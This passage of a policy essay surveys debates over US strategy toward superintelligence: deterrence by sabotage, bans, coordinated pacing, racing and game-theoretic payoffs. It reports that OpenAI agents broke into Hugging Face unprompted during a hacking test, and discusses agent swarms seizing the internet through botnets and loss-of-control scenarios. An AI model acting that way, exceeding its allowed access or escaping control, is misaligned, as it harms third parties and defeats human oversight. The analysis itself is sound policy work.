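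Chessen proposes funding what several strategies would need. Clark describes four lines of investment. The first is an "ecosystem" in which people keep real agency alongside AI, through safety research, wider sharing of benefits and preparation for disruption. The second is a security architecture that lets the government see what frontier systems at home and abroad can do, track the computing power behind them and verify any agreement. The third is an overhaul of national security institutions, and the fourth is help for citizens, firms and governments to respond, including emergency plans. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also treats the first two as prerequisites for benefiting from AI at all.

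The security architecture is the clearest argument for this approach, because knowing what foreign laboratories are building would help with Dominance, Co-development, a Moratorium or Deterrence, and MAIM could not work without it. Clark mainly concludes from the paper that the United States would have to spend a lot of money just to keep its options open. He thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a faster engine with nothing left for brakes.

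### Planning for eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who previously built AI systems for the government, reach a similar position by different reasoning. In a Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask three questions. Will AI progress reach superintelligence, or level off with uneven abilities? Are breakthroughs hard to copy or easy? Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to imitate and spread what others invent? Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

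A government using the method first picks the world it considers most likely, its base case, and tests each proposed policy there. It then asks what would prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds seem improbable. Next, it hedges by sorting policies into those that work in several worlds, those it could reverse, and those that would do damage if the base case proved false. Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for every world. Intelligence agencies would watch for movement along the three axes and revise the odds of each world.

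Export controls on chips show how the sorting works. In World One, where superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls as far as they can be enforced. In World Three, where copying is easy, the controls would be essentially useless if China had developed its own alternative hardware, but could still gain time if China was catching up through theft or imitation. In World Seven, with no superintelligence, easy copying and a racing China, the controls offer less and might even hinder the spread of American systems.

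The same test can be applied to MAIM, although Sullivan and Feldman don't do so. Four of the eight worlds contain no superintelligence to deter. Where rivals can copy quickly, wrecking one project achieves less, and Sullivan and Feldman recommend resilience over containment. If China isn't racing, Washington has no Chinese bid to stop, although there might be an American bid for Beijing to stop. An American threat of sabotage is therefore most clearly useful in World One. World One shouldn't count as just one case in eight, because the worlds aren't equally likely and Sullivan and Feldman single it out as having the highest stakes.

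Policy also affects which world comes about. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing "overnight". A public threat against Chinese data centres might have a similar effect by persuading Beijing that Washington regards frontier AI as decisive, so a plan written for World One could help bring it about.

### What counts as a no-regret measure

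If nobody can choose among the strategies yet, a government can begin with the measures it would want under all of them. Mazarr and Agachi end their survey of six archetypal AI strategies with several such "no-regret" steps. They present these as the initial foundations of a national strategy rather than a substitute for one.

Several proposals from the same group of writers seem worth their cost on any timeline:

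- **Understanding the technology.** Mitre wants national security officials to know what current AI can do, since private companies are developing it. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) goes further and calls for a permanent capacity to anticipate breakthroughs, assess them and turn them into security capabilities before rivals do.
- **Plans for emergencies.** Mitre mentions a loss of control and a surprise Chinese lead as contingencies that need a plan in advance. RAND has collected ideas for such plans from 26 crisis games held between June 2025 and February 2026, in a later report from its *Infinite Potential* series. The games record what participants thought they would need, which isn't proof that the plans would work.
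- **Better cyber defence and recovery.** Hospitals and power companies already have to survive cyberattacks, whoever or whatever carries them out.
- **Talks with China about accidents and misuse.** RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) points to the two countries' agreement of November 2024 that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. That agreement is useful even if AI never improves again.

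Other proposals could alarm a rival. Mitre also wants the government to experiment with military uses of AI and look for possible ways to build a wonder weapon. Giving cyber operators access to the best models is sensible on any timeline, but Beijing could see a search for wonder weapons as the start of a bid for dominance. A government might regret the search for that reason even if it found nothing.

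Hardening data centres is another measure that may not be neutral between strategies. It protects against saboteurs whether or not superintelligence is near, but it also removes the vulnerability that Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve, and so favours other strategies over theirs.

### Can a government keep its options open for too long?

The most serious objection to this approach is that keeping options open can become a reason never to decide. An official who dislikes every available choice can always ask for another year of evidence, and Freedom of Action provides five subjects to ask about. If the threshold to AGI is unknowable, as Mitre and Predd suspect it may be, no event will force a decision, and companies will keep building in the meantime. If Clark is right about current American policy, failing to decide amounts to choosing Acceleration.

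Delay weakens deterrence more than it weakens most other options. Officials can write an emergency plan in secret and use it when the emergency comes, but they have to announce a red line well before anyone reaches it.

Proponents of preparing without committing to one strategy have a good answer to the charge of inaction. RAND's paper on AI resilience rejects the existing wait-and-see approach, which RAND says has failed to strengthen society against AI's shocks. Freedom of Action would require large, immediate spending. Chessen also accepts that options expire, since half of his argument is a warning about committing too late.

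The objection about indecision is harder to answer. Sullivan and Feldman come closest to doing so, because their method requires a government to name a base case and have officials ready to recommend changes when another world begins to look more likely. But they don't say how far the odds must move before policy should change, and without such a rule officials can still put off a decision for another year. One remedy, which follows from Chessen's own reasoning, is to set a deadline for each option, such as the last year in which a government could start building an inspection system and still expect to finish in time. Setting those deadlines would require the forecasts that this camp hoped to do without, though a rough range might be enough.

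Some options are also incompatible, however much a government spends. Washington could study both Rideout and MAIM for a while, and could strengthen hospitals and power grids without choosing between them. But starting to disperse and harden its data centres on a large scale would move it away from MAIM, even if no one had announced a decision.

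## The case that superintelligence is too distant or too vague to plan around

Sceptics think that trying to date superintelligence, even roughly, is a distraction, but for different reasons. Some expect even very capable AI to take decades to change who holds power. Others say that planning for superintelligence takes effort away from using the AI that already exists, or doubt that today's language models can ever become generally intelligent. Another objection is that the word "superintelligence" may not name anything a policy could refer to. These arguments are independent, and the events of 2026 have weakened some more than others.

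### Capability is not power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity and the internet, one that will transform society gradually and under human control. In their account, researchers first invent methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and developers then build applications on them. People and organisations adopt the applications and, slowest of all, reorganise their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this last part to take decades even if the laboratories move very fast.

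The main precedent cited for slow adoption is the electric factory. Owners who only swapped the steam engine for an electric generator gained little. The big gains came nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station opened, because owners first had to lay out whole factories around the production line. Dangerous work adds further delays. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a health software company, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis in testing but didn't help with new patients. People may also adopt a tool but use it little. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

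Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but think people can keep very capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan gives the example of medicine. An AI might propose a cure quickly, but clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. If weapons and economic strength work the same way, a rival that finished a superintelligent system tomorrow would still be years from dominating anyone. Other states could watch its power grow and respond then, so they would have much less reason to threaten its data centres beforehand.

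But weapons may not work the same way, and the 2025 essay explicitly leaves military AI out. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a law firm to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan grant this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepted their view of jobs but thought AI's risks abnormal. They reply that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Their evidence is encouraging. For years free programs have found software flaws at a scale no human could match, and those programs became core tools of defence. But defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers, whereas the MAIM argument is about a state with a tool that nobody else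 has.

They therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They would fund early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for hospitals and power grids. They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit how many actors have powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no such bottleneck. Freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions gain little time and would have to become ever more intrusive. The same reasoning counts against sabotage, because a state that loses a data centre keeps its knowledge and can try again somewhere harder to hit.

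Resilience carries a risk if they are wrong. They also favour releasing open models and spreading control among many regulators, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend doing this cautiously and being ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't want governments to weigh policies by the probability of catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from the many past ones, but there have been no superintelligences to learn from, and estimates of the risk differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that these estimates are unreliable. Still, a government that spends nothing on a danger is treating it as very unlikely, even if it never estimates the probability.

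A September 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, wouldn't lead to superintelligence. Its reason is that the obstacles to power lie outside the system, and a better design can't remove them. A footnote adds that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. That caveat is reasonable for a scholar, but it can't reassure a government much, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to come from recursive self-improvement.

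*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced the fast-takeoff scenario AI 2027, disputes the claims that AI will diffuse slowly and that it faces strict speed limits, among others. Narayanan holds that AI will often have to learn unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked him what happens if AI learns skills where data are plentiful and applies them where data are scarce. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that gradual impacts would not show that AI is normal, because the impacts may be gradual only at first.

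*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that both sides expect AI to behave mostly like a normal tool until strong AGI appears, if it does, and to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029. Narayanan's measurements fit that expectation. His team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability includes whether an agent succeeds at the same task every time and whether people can undo its mistakes.

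Other results from 2026 are less favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Their original essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, because humans are already near the limit. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. People often give to charity willingly, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out about an earlier experiment, so this doesn't refute the prediction, but it does make the supposed limit look doubtful.

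Their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it, has held up less well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as the evaluation organisation METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). This happened during a test of the agents' hacking skills, so slow adoption of AI did not prevent it.

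### The cost of chasing AGI

Another objection is that planning for superintelligence draws effort away from using existing AI. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University, made this objection in a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, "The Cost of the AGI Delusion." According to AllMind's summary, which has the same title, they think the limits of current AI make superintelligence unlikely soon. They want the United States to stop chasing it and put existing AI to work across government and industry, as China is doing.

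This is mainly an argument against racing to build AGI, and MAIM's proponents also oppose a race for dominance. A crash programme would tie up chips, money and researchers. A red line mostly takes officials' attention and diplomatic goodwill, although the surveillance and cyberattack capabilities needed to back it would require many of the specialists whom agencies want for adopting AI. Someone can consistently think that a race is foolish and that a rival might run one anyway, and Eric Schmidt seems to have held both views. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* mentions a New York Times article in which he and Selina Xu argued against obsessing over AGI, within months of the paper in which he proposed deterring rivals from superintelligence.

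Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under Bill Clinton, is more specific about where the effort should go. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, Danzig (2025) warns officials that they urgently need to prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity. He explained the urgency in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. AI automates both the defence of software and attacks on it, so whoever has this capability first gains a large but short-lived advantage. A country with that advantage could patch its systems before anyone attacked them. It could also plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's software to deter it.

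Danzig thinks AI could bring changes as large as the shift from feudalism to capitalism, perhaps in less than a decade. But he calls AI "spiky", meaning it advances quickly in some skills and slowly in others, and he doubts that AGI will arrive like a messiah and make everything else irrelevant. Officials who expect it to have an excuse for doing nothing now. He sees a precedent in the early nuclear age, when people thought the bomb had made strong conventional forces unnecessary, then found that they needed both.

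Danzig refuses to plan around superintelligence but still arrives at a form of deterrence, aimed at cyberattacks and based on existing tools. The hidden access he describes might also let a state disable a rival's AI project. A government that took his advice would gain part of what MAIM requires without taking a view on superintelligence. It would still lack a red line and a way to tell when a rival had crossed it.

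Developments since the interview have strengthened his case. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that leading models now have remarkable cyber capabilities and that, on most assessments, China either has similar models already or will have them in slightly less than a year. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI to ease the shortage of experts, which has been the main thing keeping cyber operations from having strategic effects. Horowitz and Kahn can welcome this as another reason to adopt existing AI, but it slightly weakens their premise, because the limits of AI have moved quickly in at least one field that matters to armies.

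Asked how the Pentagon should divide its limited capacity between present AI and much stronger systems that might come soon, Danzig wanted more emphasis on the present. He argued that expertise and good relations with AI companies are also the best preparation for an uncertain future. That seems right for most of the budget, but a small staff could still debate competing strategies for superintelligence, as RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* recommends, without delaying present work such as software patching.

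### Can language models get there?

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus think the AI industry is taking the wrong approach. LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, argues that people and animals learn how the world works by watching it and acting in it. In his view, text records only a little of that knowledge, so a system that learns mainly from text lacks the internal model it would need to predict the results of its actions and plan. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His standard for AGI is demanding; an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) lists him among those who think it must operate in the physical world.

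Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones, so reliable reasoning will also need explicit rules and symbols. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he calls forecasts of imminent AGI badly mistaken and blames the people who made them for accelerating the development they had hoped to slow. In September 2026 he was still disputing that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

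Narayanan suspects that AI struggles with creativity because it does best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody knows how to check creativity. A person who sleeps on a problem may come back with a better way of representing it, which in his view today's systems can't do. He calls these ideas hypotheses, and his team has begun to test how well AI does open-ended research. They gave agents a few thousand dollars and two machine-learning problems that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers and the researchers could judge the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports that the agents did all the engineering but that the original researchers rejected both results. *At a glance*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, lists the finding under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended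 AI research". Two problems are a tiny sample, and the "yet" leaves open the possibility that later agents will succeed.

Marcus's argument has weakened the most this year. In March, no leading model had reached 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar puzzles. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both 2026). LeCun's argument has weakened less, because solving puzzles on a screen shows little about acting in the physical world. But an AI that could write software and run AI research might be dangerous without acting in the physical world.

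LeCun also doubts only that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks other methods could, and if he is right, a red line based on the size of language-model training runs might miss the project that gets there. His doubts and Marcus's suggest that governments may have more time. According to an article in Lawfare, even a ten-year delay beyond the forecasts of AGI by 2027 would change the right policy. But neither man's argument guarantees that delay, and a government that relied on it would be betting that nobody finds a working method sooner.

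### A word without a threshold

However near or distant superintelligence is, policymakers have to specify when a deterrence policy applies, which is hard because people use "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely. Lindsay (2025) complains in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that definitions of AGI are "all over the map".

A July 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion goes further. It responds to an earlier article there by Andrea Miotti, who called for a treaty to ban superintelligence. The essay treats intelligence as a subjective judgement, like beauty, and cites the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have several distinct intelligences. If intelligence has no common scale, no machine can pass the human level on it. The essay also argues that self-improvement could not run away, because nearly every real process eventually stops improving.

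Neither point helps a defence ministry much. Chess programs beat every human player although nobody has settled what intelligence is, and a state whose networks kept failing under attack would not need a definition to recognise the threat. Self-improvement may level off only far above human ability, so the essay would have to show where it stops.

AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* has a better version of the objection. It says that a company's declaration that it has built AGI is "not an actionable event", because no sudden change in AI's properties or effects comes with it. Even companies with a great deal of money at stake have had trouble with the term. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used to let OpenAI's board declare AGI and withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. natlikethat, in *Why there is no AGI*, reports that the two companies replaced the clause in April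 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. States can't replace a red line with a fixed date, because a rival's project won't progress on their schedule.

The usual reply is to replace the broad terms with a specific capability, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with fully autonomous AI research. This helps, but Narayanan argues in his keynote that this capability is vague too. When a company announces that its AI has built its own successor, it may mean that software tried many small changes and kept the ones that worked, which programs have done for years, or that AI has replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. Higher test scores won't settle where a red line belongs between the two. If Washington sets it near the first, ordinary companies will cross it constantly, and if it sets it near the second, a rival may cross it only when sabotage is no longer possible.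 Negotiators could try to agree on a list of research tasks that an AI must not complete unaided, but each side would then have to let the other test its AI.

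## The case that superintelligence is near but deterrence is the wrong response

Some of the people who expect superintelligence soonest would rather ban the technology, slow it down by agreement or build it first than have governments threaten one another's data centres. They mostly share the fears of Hendrycks and colleagues, but think a government could do better by persuading its rivals or getting ahead of them.

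### Banning superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued for a ban on superintelligence in Persuasion in June 2026. He argues that a nuclear weapon is a tool that people decide to use, whereas a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives with nobody in control. He sees no technical solution to this problem in sight, and he says that even if a scientist found one, nothing would stop a less careful company or country from going ahead without it. On this view, it hardly matters who builds superintelligence first, so each government has as much reason to stop its own laboratories as to stop a rival's.

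Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement under which other countries do the same. If an outsider tried to build it, the members would respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. His proposal keeps a form of deterrence but leaves out sabotage, and it would hold the United States to the same rule as the other members.

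He points to the supply chain as evidence that governments could verify such a ban. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and most of the leading designs come from NVIDIA. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from free satellite images. This evidence would help inspectors find data centres and count chips, but a ban would also need people or monitoring equipment inside the buildings, and China would have to let them in.

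Miotti fears that within a few years better algorithms and chips could let someone build superintelligence with so few resources that no one would notice. So the deadline for a useful ban may pass before superintelligence arrives. The same trend would keep weakening a ban already in force, unless the ban also covered research into better algorithms.

Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The United States might race to build it and then control everyone else's development. Governments might continue to leave companies mostly alone. States might hold one another back by threatening sabotage. Or they might build a shared "off switch",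 the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use it to halt frontier development worldwide.

Barnett and Scher rate the American project as high-risk for war, loss of control and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate the sabotage regime as high-risk for war and medium-risk for loss of control, and the halt as low-risk for both. These ratings are their own judgements. The ratings also make the halt look somewhat better than it is, because they describe what happens if it works, and its main listed drawback is that it is difficult to implement.

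Barnett and Scher object that a sabotage regime needs security to stay within a narrow range. A laboratory must be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists, yet exposed enough for a rival state to see its work and disrupt it. They think both visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably high today, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips. But they warn that if training came to need fewer chips, or laboratories got much better at keeping states out, sabotage would no longer be a credible threat.

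A halt would require governments to know where the advanced chips are, check that nobody is using them for forbidden work, and keep important algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) from leaking. It might last decades while researchers learned to build superintelligence safely. But Barnett and Scher want governments to build the off switch first, and a government could support that without believing it will ever need a halt.

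Defenders of deterrence can reply that a ban needs a threat to back it up. A leader who expects superintelligence to bring dominance may accept sanctions to get it, and other countries would then have to choose between sabotage and giving in. Hendrycks and colleagues would start with a deterrence standoff and leave a supervised international project for later. Barnett and Scher take that sequence seriously and ask how a sabotage regime might become an off-switch agreement. That transition could easily fail, since a government that has just lost a data centre to foreign hackers may be unwilling to admit foreign inspectors.

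### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

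The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their proposal is similar to MIRI's off switch, although many of the signatories are building the technology MIRI wants to stop.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to speed up the development of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them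 about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he believes even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
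2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to arrange among themselves.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance.

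Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. It adds that Anthropic was preparing for a possible public share offering and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work.

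Governments were less welcoming. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American hegemony. Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, describes an essay published that month in which China's minister of state security worried most about deepfakes and influence operations and didn't mention human extinction. She expects Beijing to reject a pause dictated by Washington but thinks the two countries could share information about dangers they both recognise. Both governments sounded more receptive in November, but the guardrails Trump said he and Xi had agreed on are not a slowdown.

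At the end of that month Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation. Under one of them, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effect with his group's forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has promised to try would delay them by roughly 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they are generous in applying the longer wait to every small improvement from January 2027. Amodei will need much stronger measures to gain the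 extra year or two he wants.

Lifland also thinks a year or two is too little. He expects making superintelligence safe to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an agreement with Beijing is probably unavoidable. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. That is a fair request, because the objection about China would no longer apply.

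Without Chinese cooperation, Amodei's slowdown works only if it is shorter than the American lead. The Center for Strategic and International Studies puts that lead at less than a year for models with strong hacking skills. Amodei hopes to protect the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by guarding models against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures make his third step harder, since Beijing would have to accept a slower race while Washington worked to keep China behind.

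Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* objects that nobody could verify China's compliance, so an agreement would slow only the United States. It overstates how hidden AI development is, but pacing does seem harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. An inspector would have to find out whether a company had used its newest model in its own research, which is hard to tell from outside. thezvi reports that even the companies that volunteered for embedded evaluators have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

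Supporters of MAIM can reply that China has little reason to slow down just because America does so voluntarily, but that the prospect of losing an expensive project would give it one. Under MAIM, China also wouldn't have to accept second place.

### Racing to win

In a 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military and economic advantage, and that the free world's survival depended on staying ahead of authoritarian powers. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its Manhattan Project-like programme that November. In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

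The idea still has defenders, including Trump. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because the Chinese Communist Party already uses it to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments. The company judged that democracies were well ahead in computing power but that Chinese models were not far behind. Amodei's call for pacing only partly revises this position, since he wants a slower race but still wants to win it.

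Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. One reason this might be true is that leaders may find a finished system easier to judge than a rumoured one. But if the finished system can disarm every other country, judging it correctly won't reassure their leaders.

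Racing needs no verification or trust, which explains much of its appeal. But it works only if superintelligence is near enough for a crash programme to reach and the winner can control what it builds. Rivals must also fail to steal the technology, catch up or attack before the winner's lead becomes decisive. Defenders of deterrence doubt that rivals would hold off. The TIME essay asks Americans to imagine China on the verge of an AI monopoly. If Washington would threaten Chinese data centres, it should expect Beijing to threaten American ones when the positions are reversed. A supporter of racing could borrow an answer from Mazarr, who thinks MAIM's basic threat isn't credible.

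### When does holding back pay?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is bad even for the likely winner. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, a higher bar than most definitions set. They grant at first that someone could build it soon and that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. They then examine the downsides of racing.

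Even if an AGI obeyed its owners, several dangers would remain. A rival might start a preventive war, a small group might use the system to seize power, or people might gradually hand so much over to AI that they lost control. Laws and treaties could help, but they take time, and a race leaves less time for them. Racing also makes safety research less useful. Finding out that a model is dangerous does little good if the developer won't stop for fear of falling behind. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

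Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning the race to superintelligence would let a state dominate its rivals. Domination may require a large lead. For example, a state at capability level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Keeping a large lead would be hard, because rival states can steal models or sabotage the leader.

They express the argument in payoffs for two states. The numbers show only which outcomes a state prefers.

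| Outcome for one state | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the risks of a race | After also doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs in the first two columns of numbers put the states in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. With the payoffs in the last column, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing course alone.

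Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In the last column, racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. They reply that a state's choice affects its rival's. They judged in 2025 that no AGI race was under way, citing low government investment, openly released models and researchers who moved freely between countries. An American sprint might therefore start a race.

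Deterrence and cooperation are alternatives to racing because both change the payoffs. Suppose that a credible threat of sabotage cuts the value of racing alone from 3 to 2 and raises the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1, because the state that held back can still wreck the other's project. Holding back is then never worse than racing and sometimes better, provided the sabotage works and doesn't start a war. Cooperation might instead raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, for instance through joint safety research. If the other payoffs stay as they are in the last column, holding back pays for a state that thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Verification helps by giving it grounds to think so. (Both sets of changes are invented, and here the size of the numbers matters as well as their order.)

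Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, partly because they expect deterrence to be temporary. They expect algorithms and chips to improve until developers no longer need large data centres that a rival could hit. If AI projects also became resistant to hackers, missiles would be the only remaining means of attack, and using them would risk nuclear escalation. But they can't say whether deterrence or a race carries the greater nuclear risk, and they would consider deterrence most seriously if a catastrophe or a rival's domination looked imminent. Their case is therefore much stronger against racing than against MAIM.

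*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses similar games, in which sabotage is one of the moves open to the United States and China. In the single-round version, the equilibrium is for both states to sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. This supports the claim in the MAIM proposal that great powers would resort to sabotage, but not the hope that the threat alone would be enough, since both states in the game carry it out.

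Root then adds wonder weapons, pre-emptive strikes and repeated rounds, and finds that each makes competition worse. The last result is surprising because repetition usually helps rivals cooperate by letting each punish the other's cheating in later rounds. Perhaps a state that expects a decisive weapon doubts that there will be later rounds.

Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control. The first column of payoffs in the table shows how this could work. Suppose a state that races while the other holds back faces a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophe it values at minus 10. Its expected payoff falls from 4 to 2.6, below the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. But if its leaders put the chance at 1 in 100, they expect 3.86 and race. A slowdown therefore depends on what leaders in Beijing and Washington believe about the danger as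 well as on inspections, and an agreement could fail because one side thinks the other's fears are exaggerated.

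## How soon forecasters expect superintelligence

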